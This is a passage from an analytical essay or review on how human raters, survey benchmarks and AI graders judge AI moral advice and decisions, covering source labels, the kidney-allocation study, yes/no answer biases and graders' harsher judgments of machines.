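Shifting standards can also mislead people who read the results. Biernat and Danaher had 46 students write an email as the president of a student organization, then sent them all the same lukewarm feedback on their leadership. Women and men considered it equally positive, but women took it to mean a lower grade and a smaller cash award, averaging 1.96 on a five-point scale against 2.58 for men. The sample was small, and without a group that received no feedback, the researchers couldn't be sure the feedback caused the difference. Someone who reads that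 an AI scored "good" on ethics may likewise wonder how good that is by human standards, which a subjective scale doesn't show.

### Permissibility or blame

The model applies to one question at a time, and *t*, *b* and *g* can differ between questions. In the drone experiments by Malle and colleagues, humans and machines would roughly tie on the question of what the agent should do. On blame, machines would do relatively better when the agents canceled the strike than when they launched it, because participants blamed the pilot more for canceling.

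Changing the question can also change whether humans or machines are judged more favorably. Bigman and Gray found that participants considered it more permissible for a human than for a machine to decide on parole, while Maninger and Shank found that participants blamed machines less than humans for everyday misconduct. The studies also used different scenes and participants, so comparing them can't show how much of the reversal comes from the question.

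The 2015 experiments allow a closer comparison between wrongness and blame, since both used the miners' dilemma. With the average blame ratings from the first experiment, the same calculation gives an expected blame of

human: 24.7 + 23.0*p*

robot: 34.3 + 7.2*p*

These lines cross at about 0.61 rather than 0.29. Between those values, which agent is judged more favorably depends on whether raters are asked about wrongness or blame. If both agents divert the train in 40% of cases, raters call the human's decision wrong more often (28.6% against 23.2%) but blame the robot more (37.2 against 33.9). This calculation has the same weakness as the last one, and different people answered the two questions. Even so, it shows that a difference in standards can produce opposite rankings from identical conduct in the same dilemmas.

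The lower blame score is not a general sign of better ethics. Kneer and Stuart's participants blamed the simplest farming robot least, but thought the company more reckless for using it. A developer who wanted only to reduce the blame its system received might succeed by making the system seem too simple to know better.

### Ratings as training data

The distortion described so far affects only the scores. If developers train a model on labelled ratings, the distortion could also affect the model's behavior. What follows is an inference from the rating model and from how models are usually trained on human feedback, because none of the experiments above trained a model on the ratings it collected.

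Suppose a language model produces two answers to the same dilemma, and a rater who knows that an AI wrote them picks the better one. L is 1 for both answers, so any fixed penalty *t* cancels out. What remains is

difference in rating = difference in quality + (*b* + *g*) × difference in u + error

A rater who thought a person had written both answers would use *b* instead of *b* + *g*. Training on many choices made with *b* + *g* would therefore reward the model for meeting the norms people hold for machines, even if the raters disliked AI in general and would have marked all its answers down. This general dislike does no harm in this kind of training, though it is a serious problem when an evaluator compares an AI with humans.

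In the 2015 percentages, diverting the train rather than leaving it on course raises the share of "wrong" judgments by 34 points for a human and lowers it by 17 points for a robot. Training a model on ratings collected under an AI label would therefore teach it to divert the train, while ratings collected under a human label would teach it not to.

This also affects later comparisons. Suppose a model has learned to divert every time, and people never do. Under accurate labels, 13% of raters would call the model's choices wrong and 15% would call the people's choices wrong. The scores are almost equal, even though the model and the people do opposite things in every case, because each does what raters want from its kind. If the evaluator removed the labels and raters assumed that a person had written everything, the share calling the model's choices wrong would rise from 13% to 49%.

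Effects this large are unlikely in ordinary trolley cases, given how poorly the wrongness result has replicated. Chen and Xie also report Kneer and Viehoff's view that such differences are unlikely to appear in standard sacrificial dilemmas, where most people already favor saving the larger number. The effect could be larger for questions such as how to distribute scarce medicine, if people do want more fairness from an AI. It also depends on whether raters are judging the model's own decision or its advice to someone else. If a man asks a chatbot whether he should divert the train, he is the one who will act, so even a rater who sees the AI label may apply the human norm.

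The norms that raters apply to a machine may also depend on whether they think about the people who made it. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 78.7% said the repair robot should divert the train, but only 65.3% said the company's engineers should program it to, a statistically significant difference (*p* = .001). Raters who think of an AI as an independent agent could therefore reward behavior they would reject as a design decision. Chen and Xie warn that people may object to a system's behavior once they learn that someone deliberately programmed it.

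The description of the robot didn't specify whether engineers had written explicit rules for it or trained it on data. People might be less strict about behavior that a model learned from thousands of ratings, because no engineer chose it directly. But the developer who collects the ratings still decides what label raters see and what question they answer, and both could change what the model learns to do.

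## Ratings of AI moral advice when the source is hidden, guessed or disclosed

An evaluator who worries that the AI label distorts ratings can leave it off. Experiments on moral advice give some idea of how much difference this makes, because some researchers have hidden the source, others have asked raters to guess it, and others have disclosed it. Most of the language models tested are several generations old, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the designs are more useful because evaluators still choose between them.

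### Hidden sources

In blind ratings by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's answers mostly scored higher than students' answers. The questions covered acts from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The human answers came from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course, and two trained raters picked the best answer to each question, partly by how much they agreed with it. The researchers used GPT-4's first answer each time rather than selecting the best of several. They corrected grammar in both sets of answers where necessary and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

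For each pair, participants answered ten questions by choosing one author, the other or neither. On average, GPT-4 led the students by 3.0 pairs out of ten for intelligence, 2.4 for rationality, 1.5 for trustworthiness and 1.2 for virtue. It had no lead for compassion. The researchers describe the overall effect as large (*r* = −0.64), but this statistic mainly reflects how consistently participants favored GPT-4, and they often favored it only slightly. A participant who called GPT-4 more virtuous in five pairs, the student more virtuous in four, and neither in one would be close to the average for virtue.

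After the ratings, the researchers asked who had written the answers. The options were high school students, undergraduates, philosophy graduate students and "some other source". Only 7 of the 286 participants named an AI. The researchers had left AI off the list to avoid suggesting it, but someone who vaguely suspected an AI may still have chosen "undergraduates". The participants had also made little recent use of chatbots. People who read chatbot prose every day might recognize it without being prompted, so an evaluator can't assume that today's raters would be as unlikely to suspect an AI.

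The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Depending on the pair, between 58% and 82% chose correctly, and four in five participants were right more than half the time. People could often recognize GPT-4's answers once they knew to look for them, but this doesn't undermine the blind ratings, because hardly anyone seems to have been looking while they rated.

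Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. If so, they would probably have identified it more often for serious wrongs, such as arson or shooting a dog, than for breaches of convention, because GPT-4's lead was larger for the serious wrongs. Instead, they identified it slightly less often (70% against 73%). When asked how the answers differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. They said this after learning that a computer was involved, so it may not describe what they had noticed earlier.

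#### Style or substance

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply published in the same journal, attributes GPT-4's advantage to style. The original design easily allows this explanation, since the answers differed in both length and vocabulary. GPT-4's averaged 405 characters, a quarter more than the students' 324. On the robbery, the student wrote that the man had hurt an innocent person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction. Both answers condemn the act for what it does to the victim and for the robber's motive, but a rater could easily mistake GPT-4's more formal wording for deeper thought.

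A company that wants to know which answers its customers will prefer can count style as part of the product, but someone comparing the moral reasoning of models and people has to separate the reasoning from the style. Style is also hard to distinguish from content. Naming the right that a robber violates may be a flourish, or it may describe more exactly what he did wrong. Aharoni and colleagues similarly note that readers use word choice to infer what a message means.

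The comparison also depends on who supplies the human answers. The best of 68 students' answers is a higher standard than an average student's, but most of us wouldn't ask first-year philosophy students about a moral problem. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, used a stronger human source, an ethicist who advises newspaper readers. According to the summary in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), people rated the model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than the ethicist's.

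Comparing the model with a professional columnist makes it harder to attribute the model's higher ratings to careless writing by the human. Style could still affect the ratings, because a columnist writes to interest readers as well as to advise them, and a model may write more like what raters expect advice to sound like. Even if most raters prefer the model's advice to an expert's, that doesn't show the model has greater expertise. Where philosophers disagree about the right answer, raters can only report which answer seems better to them.

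### Guessed sources

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) measured what raters believed about the source of each answer. They first had 30 people and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, davinci-002 and davinci-003, respond to 60 scenarios with a yes or no and a written justification. Some scenarios raised no moral question, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar, or "personal" ones, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop it.

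Another 230 participants then read about 45 responses each. For every response, they said whether a human or an AI had written it and whether they agreed with the decision and with the justification. They knew that some responses came from an AI, and they earned five cents for each correct guess. Participants who read human and davinci-002 responses guessed correctly 64% of the time, and those who read human and davinci-003 responses did so 71% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%.

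The researchers compared agreement in two ways. They sorted the responses by true author, to see whether people agreed more with what humans had written. Then they sorted the same responses by guessed author, to see whether people agreed more with what they *thought* humans had written. The two comparisons can point in opposite directions, as in these invented figures for 100 AI responses and 100 human ones:

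| True author | Guessed author | Number of responses | Number agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 60 | 30 |
| AI | Human | 40 | 32 |
| Human | AI | 40 | 14 |
| Human | Human | 60 | 39 |

Here participants agree with more of the AI's responses (62) than the humans' (53). But they agree with only 44 of the 100 responses they think an AI wrote, compared with 71 of the 100 they think humans wrote.

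The real results partly followed this pattern. The table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's *d*, for the davinci-002 and davinci-003 groups combined.

| Type of scenario | By true author | By guessed author |
|---|---|---|
| No moral question | Human responses favored (0.58) | Supposedly human responses favored (0.67) |
| Impersonal dilemma | No clear difference (0.19) | Supposedly human responses favored (0.31) |
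| Personal dilemma | AI responses favored (0.49) | Supposedly human responses favored (0.50) |

Garcia and colleagues describe the last row as a paradox, in which people prefer an AI's moral judgments but deny that an AI made them. The combined figures do show this, but the two halves of the paradox come mainly from different participants. In personal dilemmas, those who read davinci-003's responses significantly favored the ones the AI had actually written, while their guesses about who wrote them made no clear difference to their agreement (*d* = 0.11). Among those who read davinci-002's responses, agreement depended heavily on the guess (*d* = 0.84), but the preference for responses actually written by the AI was not significant. This split, which the researchers mention among their limitations, makes the paradox much less secure than the combined result suggests.

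#### Does the guess change the rating?

Garcia and colleagues call the lower agreement with responses that participants attributed to an AI an "anti-AI bias", which implies that people disagree with a response because they think an AI wrote it. But the researchers measured participants' guesses rather than assigning them, so the disagreement could instead have led to the guess. A participant who finds a justification cold or repellent may conclude that a machine wrote it. The researchers suggest something similar when they say that people may be uncomfortable preferring an AI's judgment and so attribute the judgment they prefer to a human.

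The wording could also affect both participants' guesses about the source and their agreement with the answer. The researchers found that participants took brevity, typing errors and words such as "I" as signs of a human author, but none of these features consistently affected agreement. This is some evidence against the simplest stylistic explanation of GPT-4's earlier success, that people prefer longer and tidier answers. However, Aharoni and colleagues also asked which author was more intelligent and virtuous, and a polished answer can impress readers without making them agree more with its verdict.

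To make the sources harder to tell apart, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's justifications in one or two short sentences, with occasional spelling mistakes. Participants who read the rewritten versions identified the source more often than chance, but less than 60% of the time. They still treated an error as a sign of a human author, even though the rewritten responses contained about as many errors as the human ones. They also still agreed more with responses they believed were human (*d* = 0.40).

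With the rewritten responses, participants no longer favored the AI in personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues think this probably means the quality of the language affects how acceptable a judgment seems. I don't find this convincing, because davinci-002 had no significant advantage in those dilemmas before the rewriting.

 Cutting a justification to fewer than 120 characters also removes reasons as well as polish.

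Participants may also have used moral content as a clue. In the rewritten responses, words such as "save" and "sacrificing" were associated with guesses that an AI was the author. In all three sets of responses, words about lives and deaths were associated with disagreement. Yet the models were no more utilitarian than the people, and davinci-003 endorsed the sacrifice less often than people did in personal dilemmas. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the models' utilitarian preferences were much stronger than people's in these dilemmas, but the 2026 version withdraws that claim.

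The evidence about particular words is fairly weak. It comes from statistical models that predict participants' guesses and agreement from the text, and in the 2024 version these models predicted agreement correctly only 63% of the time. Words such as "deaths" also appear mostly in personal dilemmas, where people were already reluctant to endorse the sacrifice. The results for these words may therefore reflect which dilemma participants were reading about more than how they reacted to cost-benefit reasoning.

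### Disclosed sources

Researchers can use labels to randomly assign what participants believe about the source of advice, instead of only measuring those beliefs. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, reported four studies with 2,604 participants in total. The first two, with about 1,000 British participants each, compared identical advice under different labels. Some participants read about human experts who drew on extensive training, and others read about artificial advisers that drew on the latest machine learning.

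In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby so the soldiers don't find them. In another, poisonous gas is flowing into a room with several people, and someone can redirect it to a room with only one. Advisers who recommended the utilitarian choice appealed to the greater good. Those who recommended the deontological choice said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Each participant saw one adviser of each kind, each in a different dilemma.

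In both experiments, participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them for other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following their advice. In the rating model, most of this looks like *t*, a deduction for the AI label regardless of the advice. But in the first experiment, the AI label reduced trust more when the victim's death was a side effect than when it was the means of saving the others.

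There is less evidence for *g*, a different standard for utilitarian advice from an AI. In the second experiment, recommending a sacrifice reduced trust in human advisers more than trust in AI advisers, after adjusting for whether participants agreed with the advice (*p* = .019). But the first experiment included the same two dilemmas, the baby in the cellar and a road accident, and the same analysis showed no significant difference (*p* = .167). The effect needs to be replicated before evaluators can rely on it.

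#### Predicting is different from approving

Participants in the second experiment also reported how surprised they were by the advice, and their answers showed that they expected more utilitarian advice from an AI than from a human. This resembles the claim that people expect robots to sacrifice one person for the good of many, but in that claim "expect" refers to what a robot should do. Myers and Everett measured predictions about what an AI will say. Someone can predict that an AI will give utilitarian advice without thinking that it should.

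In the second experiment, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less than deontological ones under both labels. This held for the sacrificial dilemmas and for milder ones, such as whether to spend a week building houses for strangers or looking after one's lonely mother. If people think of machines as utilitarian, this could still affect ratings when the source is hidden, because they may take a utilitarian answer for a machine's, as Garcia and colleagues' participants perhaps did.

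Predictions about an adviser's future advice also help explain why people might trust identical advice less when it comes from an AI. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser thought they would be less likely to agree with it in future than with a human. Trusting an adviser partly means predicting how good their next advice will be, and one good answer is limited evidence of that. Raters can therefore consider two answers equally good and still have a reason, right or wrong, to trust one author more than the other.

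#### Rating the advice or the adviser

Landes and colleagues asked separate questions about the advice and the adviser. In their first experiment, 189 British participants considered six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, which was selfish for some participants and altruistic for others. The label attributed it either to ChatGPT-4o or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

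The label made no detectable difference to how good participants thought the advice was (*p* = .92), but it did affect what they thought of the adviser. On a 100-point scale, they rated the philosopher's reliability at 57.6 and the AI's at 51.1. They also considered the philosopher more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic. When it was selfish, they trusted neither adviser much, and there was no clear difference between the two.

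Evaluators may find that labeling the source has no effect when they ask which answer is better, but a substantial effect when they ask which author is more trustworthy. Aharoni and colleagues mixed both kinds of question in their blind ratings, which was reasonable because hardly any raters suspected an AI. With accurate labels, raters answering the same questionnaire could score a model higher than a human for the quality of its answers but lower for its character.

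#### Trust and persuasion

Participants were persuaded by the AI's advice even though they trusted the AI less. They answered on a scale from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the altruistic one. The gap between those who read selfish advice and those who read altruistic advice was about 13 points under one label, human or AI, and 15 under the other. Landes and colleagues conclude that the human and the AI were equally persuasive. This experiment alone is not enough to establish that, because the two-point difference between the labels has a margin of error of about 11 points. But Myers and Everett describe a similar result by Krügel and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's advice about sacrificing someone influenced people equally whether the label named ChatGPT or a human adviser.

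The second experiment by Landes and colleagues separated trust from persuasion more clearly. Its 490 participants gave their opinion on a dilemma and then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with other problems. AdviceAI gave half of them sensible answers and the rest absurd ones, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. All participants then read selfish or altruistic advice on the original dilemma, taken from the first experiment.

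Participants trusted the absurd version of AdviceAI much less, but its advice influenced them just as much. The selfish and altruistic advice moved people about 24 points apart when AdviceAI had been sensible and 29 points apart when it had been absurd, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = .30).

A third experiment, with 663 participants, varied the reasons given for a selfish recommendation. AdviceAI gave good reasons, restated the dilemma without giving any, or gave ridiculous ones, such as that laptops become sentient and resent being sold too cheaply. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. In those two groups combined, answers moved about eight points toward the selfish option. Ridiculous reasons moved answers about seven points away from it.

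Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. No group answered the dilemma twice without advice, so some of the change in participants' answers could come from thinking about it again. The comparison between good reasons and no reasons doesn't depend on that, and it gives reason not to use persuasion as a measure of the quality of moral advice. But when participants rated AdviceAI directly, they scored it highest when it gave good reasons and lowest when it gave ridiculous ones.

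### What hiding the source leaves in place

Even when the source is hidden, some raters will guess it correctly. In the rating model, suppose half the answers come from an AI and raters deduct *t* from every answer they think an AI wrote. Let *h* be the share of AI answers they attribute to an AI, and *f* the share of human answers they attribute to an AI. AI answers then lose *t*·*h* on average and human answers lose *t*·*f*, so the distortion is *t*·(*h* − *f*).

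If raters guess correctly in a share *a* of cases, then *a* = (*h* + 1 − *f*)/2, which gives

distortion = *t*·(2*a* − 1)

If everyone believes accurate labels, *a* is 1 and the AI receives the whole deduction, but if raters guess at random, *a* is 0.5 and the distortion disappears. Garcia and colleagues' participants were right 64% and 71% of the time, so a 10-point deduction would still put the AI at a disadvantage of 2.8 or 4.2 points. These figures are probably too high for an ordinary blind rating, because those participants knew that an AI was involved and earned money for identifying it. An unsure rater might also apply only part of the deduction. Almost nobody suspected an AI in Aharoni and colleagues' blind ratings, so the distortion there would have been close to zero.

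Guesses based on moral content cause a different problem. Suppose raters attribute 70% of utilitarian answers and 40% of other answers to an AI, regardless of who wrote them. With *t* = −10 and *g* = 0, utilitarian answers lose 7 points on average and other answers lose 4. This three-point difference arises even though the raters have nothing against utilitarian choices. A person who reasons in terms of costs and benefits would lose points for sounding like a machine, and a model could score higher by avoiding such language. An evaluator who saw only the scores might conclude that the raters preferred deontological answers.

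Showing raters a label doesn't guarantee that they believe it, either. Landes and colleagues attributed GPT-4o's prose to a philosopher, and a participant who recognized the style may not have believed them. If many participants doubted the label, the two groups' beliefs would have differed less than intended, and the experiment would have underestimated the label's effect. It is therefore useful to check what raters believe about the source, whether or not they see a label.

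Under every design, the result depends partly on which people the AI is compared with. In the experiment by Garcia and colleagues, the human responses came from 30 online participants who each had to justify their answers to 60 scenarios. Their justifications were short and contained typing errors, as might be expected with such a long questionnaire. A model's higher ratings than theirs are little evidence of how it compares with a thoughtful friend who knows the person asking and can ask questions in return.

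In the labelled experiments, participants know the human adviser only through a description, and its wording matters too. Myers and Everett compared an AI with a trained expert, and Landes and colleagues compared one with a philosopher, so their results may partly reflect respect for expertise. If the label had said "a stranger on the internet", the human's advantage in trust might have been smaller or even reversed.

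## Human answers as benchmarks and AI models as judges

Recruiting people to rate a model's answers is slow and expensive, so some evaluators instead measure how closely its answers match existing human answers. Others use an *AI grader*, a second language model that rates the answers. No human rater sees a source label under either method, but different standards for humans and machines can still affect the result.

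### Who is asked to act

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Three quarters compared the model's judgments with a reference standard, such as answers from crowdworkers or experts, and all but eight posed problems that a human would face. Such scoring assumes that the right answer for a person in some situation is also right for the model.

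Suppose a hospital has one donated kidney and two patients who need it, aged 32 and 55. In a survey, people say which patient a human coordinator should choose. An evaluator could then put the case to a model in three ways:

- "You allocate kidneys at this hospital. Which patient do you choose?"
- "I allocate kidneys at this hospital. Which patient should I choose?"
- "Answer as a survey participant would. Which patient should the coordinator choose?"

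In the first wording, the model itself acts. People might let a human coordinator use judgment but want a program to draw lots, follow the waiting list or leave the choice to a doctor. In the second, the model advises a person, so the survey is a sensible reference. In the third, the model makes a prediction, which could be right even if the model would advise the coordinator to do the opposite.

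The survey can therefore be a poor guide to the first question. If 80% of people wanted a coordinator to choose the younger patient, and 80% wanted a program to draw lots, a model that drew lots would do what most people want from a program but would never give the survey's majority answer.

Evaluators often copy the human question word for word, which leaves the model's role unclear. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Sonnet dilemmas exactly as people had seen them. When the models occasionally refused, explaining that an AI has no moral preferences and cannot make decisions directly, the researchers told them to pick one of the options. This completed the dataset but discarded the responses that most clearly treated the question as one about an AI.

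The mismatch is smaller when the human answers concern a machine. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares many models with participants in the Moral Machine, who were asked what a self-driving car should do. An evaluator who uses their answers as a benchmark doesn't have to assume that people want the same from a car as from a human driver, but still has to assume that a model should recommend what the public wants.

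### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models from 2024 and 2025 with people from earlier studies of kidney allocation. The models received instructions that closely followed those given to people. The researchers told each model to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and that the other would probably die within a year. They didn't specify whether the model was making the decision or giving an opinion about it.

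In the first experiment, patients differed in age, number of dependent children and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Each model judged the same 14 pairs of patients 60 times. When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly favored younger patients and lighter drinkers, as people did. The models agreed less with people about dependent children. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer, whereas most people favored the one with more. Some other models shared the human preference when nothing else differed, but departed from it when age or drinking differed too.

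The second experiment tested which attributes mattered most. It compared eight types of patient, who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human participants generally put age first, but could prefer an older patient to a young one who drank often and had had cancer. Many models put drinking first, while two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or cancer history. Most of this disagreement would not have shown up in a test where the patients in each pair differed in only one attribute.

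A third set of pairs included some on which people were deeply divided. Where more than 90% of people agreed, the models agreed with them. On the divisive pairs, most models often chose the patient that the majority of people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work, and less to obesity and time on the waiting list.

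Some of these apparent differences in values depended on how the researchers ran the test. In the second experiment, the models could see their own earlier answers. Without that history, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first, so their priorities in this test are weak evidence of a settled moral view.

#### When the choice includes a coin flip

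Human answers varied far more than any single model's answers. In the first experiment, 17% of human answers went against the human majority for that pair, while only 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers went against that model's own majority. We should expect some of this difference, since the human answers came from many people and each model's came from a single system. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a deployed system would also answer the same kind of question many times, so its lack of variety matters in practice.

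The researchers then repeated the experiment with the option of flipping a coin. People used this option across most of the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped more often than the other models but much less often than people. Most models' behavior changed little when the researchers replaced the coin with a statement such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

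Dickerson and colleagues worry that such decisive answers hide moral uncertainty, a good reason for concern about a model that advises doctors. But their data can't show how often a program that allocates kidneys should flip a coin. A person may flip one because they can't bear to choose who dies, and may not want a program to copy that reluctance. Someone else may think a program has less right to choose than a doctor, and want it to flip coins more often.

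The researchers also trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Training raised the accuracy of the best one, Qwen-3-14B, on new decisions from 58% to 77%, and from 45% to 66% when coin flips were allowed. The trained models now flipped coins, but usually at the wrong time, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases in which a person had flipped one. But they had no information about whose decision they were predicting, and two people can answer the same question differently. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well, with 78% and 64%. The training improved the models' predictions of what people choose, which is the third question above.

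*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports a different split in healthcare decisions. Models judged how responsible patients were for harmful behavior much as people did, but didn't act on those judgments when allocating care. This doesn't necessarily contradict the kidney study, where many models put drinking ahead of age, because they may have preferred lighter drinkers for their medical prospects rather than because heavy drinkers are at fault. An evaluator who asked only about responsibility would have missed the gap.

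### Inaction and the word "no"

Some apparent moral differences come from the form of the question. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to advise people or to answer as a person would. In their first study, they gave 22 problems to 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models were more altruistic than people on the nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. On the other 13, which set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did.

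In the miners' dilemma, doing nothing is also the deontological choice, so a model that merely favors inaction will seem committed to the rule against killing. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. To distinguish this bias from commitment to a rule, an evaluator needs some dilemmas in which following the rule requires action.

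A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned toward answering "no". 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and "no" again when asked whether they should stay on the call rather than help, so its advice reverses with the wording. The wording affected people's answers much less. Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday conflicts from Reddit.

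A bias toward "no" can be mistaken for a moral difference. Suppose that people favor diverting the train 60% of the time, however the question is worded, and that a model has the same underlying tendency but automatically answers "no" half the time.

| Question | Model answers "yes" | Model's answers that favor diverting |
|---|---|---|
| Should he divert the train? | 30% | 30% |
| Should he leave the train on course? | 20% | 80% |

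The model looks far more deontological than people on the first question and far more utilitarian on the second. The two results average 55%, which is closer to the true 60%, but the automatic answers still pull the average toward an even split.

The fourth study looked for the source of these biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that tuning didn't, and neither did one tuned on data from psychology experiments. Developers therefore probably introduce the biases when they turn a model into a chatbot. Raters seem unlikely to be causing them by teaching chatbots the norms they hold for machines. People blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing, so those norms should push a model toward action.

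Other researchers have found similar problems. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned toward "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could affect a model's moral choices. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

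Newer models have such biases too, but not always toward "no". Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models with 20 dilemmas in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Huang separated each model's moral stance from its preferences for a particular word, for the option printed first, and for agreeing with what the question proposes. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on the usual comparison of opposite wordings, where −1 means always answering "no". Word preference accounted for −0.70 of this score and printed order for −0.21.

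Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08, so it would pass the usual check. But it had a bias of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, even when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no". Each of the 23 model configurations had at least one statistically significant bias.

Huang could still measure what the models favored. The models stated a decision in their own words, and a second model recorded which option they had chosen. The results agreed well with the models' ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). However, recording a decision is a fairly simple task compared with judging one, which is what an AI grader has to do.

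### AI models as graders

A language model trained on human writing may also learn to judge machines and people differently. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Road Rage Against the Machine* by giving two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, stories about car crashes. They ran many separate chats with each model and treated each chat as one participant.

Their first study repeated a Chinese experiment in which a human driver or an automated driving system causes a fatal crash. The third tested both the models and 259 Chinese adults on a new story that was unlikely to be in the models' training data. In the story, a supermarket's delivery driver or a fully automated vehicle swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. The table gives average blame on a ten-point scale.

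| | Human driver | Machine and its manufacturer | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, people | 7.42 | 7.92 | 0.27 |
| Study 1, GPT-4 | 8.30 | 9.01 | 0.99 |
| Study 3, people | 5.24 | 6.73 | 0.59 |
| Study 3, GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 3.05 |
| Study 3, GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.31 |

In the first study, GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference (*d* = −0.24). Chu and colleagues emphasize that only GPT-4 was consistently biased against machines, but GPT-3.5's answers clearly placed more blame on the machine in the third study.

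The values of *d* make the models look more biased than they were. Repeated chats with one model vary much less than answers from different people, so the same gap in points gives a larger *d* for a model. In the third study, GPT-4's gap was about five times people's in *d*, but only about twice theirs in points (2.92 against 1.49). The gap in points matters more to an evaluator who averages scores from an AI grader.

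The comparison also wasn't fully matched. The blame question for the machine covered "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", while the one for the human covered only the driver. A company that sells a faulty system may deserve blame that no individual driver would.

The second study, in which the models judged either the driver or the driverless car alone, gave mixed results. It used four accidents that began with bad luck, such as a falling tree. On scales from 0 to 1, GPT-4 rated the car's action 0.08 points more harmful and 0.08 points less morally right than the human's. GPT-3.5 also rated the car's action more harmful, by 0.07 points, but not clearly less morally right. Yet GPT-3.5 held the car less responsible than the human in all four accidents, and GPT-4 did so in two. In their explanations, the models mentioned that a car has no consciousness or intentions and that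 its developers should share the responsibility.

There is therefore good evidence that these graders judged machines more harshly on harm, but doubtful evidence that they did so on blame directed at the machine alone. The evidence also covers only two models, both from 2023, and one type of machine, cars that crash. Chatbots that give moral advice are quite different, and a grader could be hard on one and easy on the other. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, so an evaluator who uses a current model to compare humans with AI should test it for this bias first.

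#### Changing the subject of a sentence

More recent work shows that a grader's verdict can depend on who a sentence is about, even when everyone in it is human. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) started with 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard." They rewrote each one 26 times, changing the subject to "you", "they", a named person and so on, and asked nine models whether each version was fair or unfair.

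The models called sentences fair more often when the subject was singular or in the third person, and less often when it was "you". They also favored non-binary subjects and disfavored men. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, the most accurate of the nine models, was 19.6% more likely to call a sentence fair when its subject was singular, non-binary and in the third person. It was 22.9% more likely to call a sentence unfair when it addressed several men as "you".

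Some of this may be a reaction to awkward English, since one version reads "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise". The result for "you" is still a problem for benchmarks, because an evaluator who adapts a survey question for a model may change "he" to "you". This changes who is supposed to act, and could also shift the verdict for reasons unrelated to morality. None of the versions had an AI as its subject, though the same method would work for one.

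#### Same verdict, different motives

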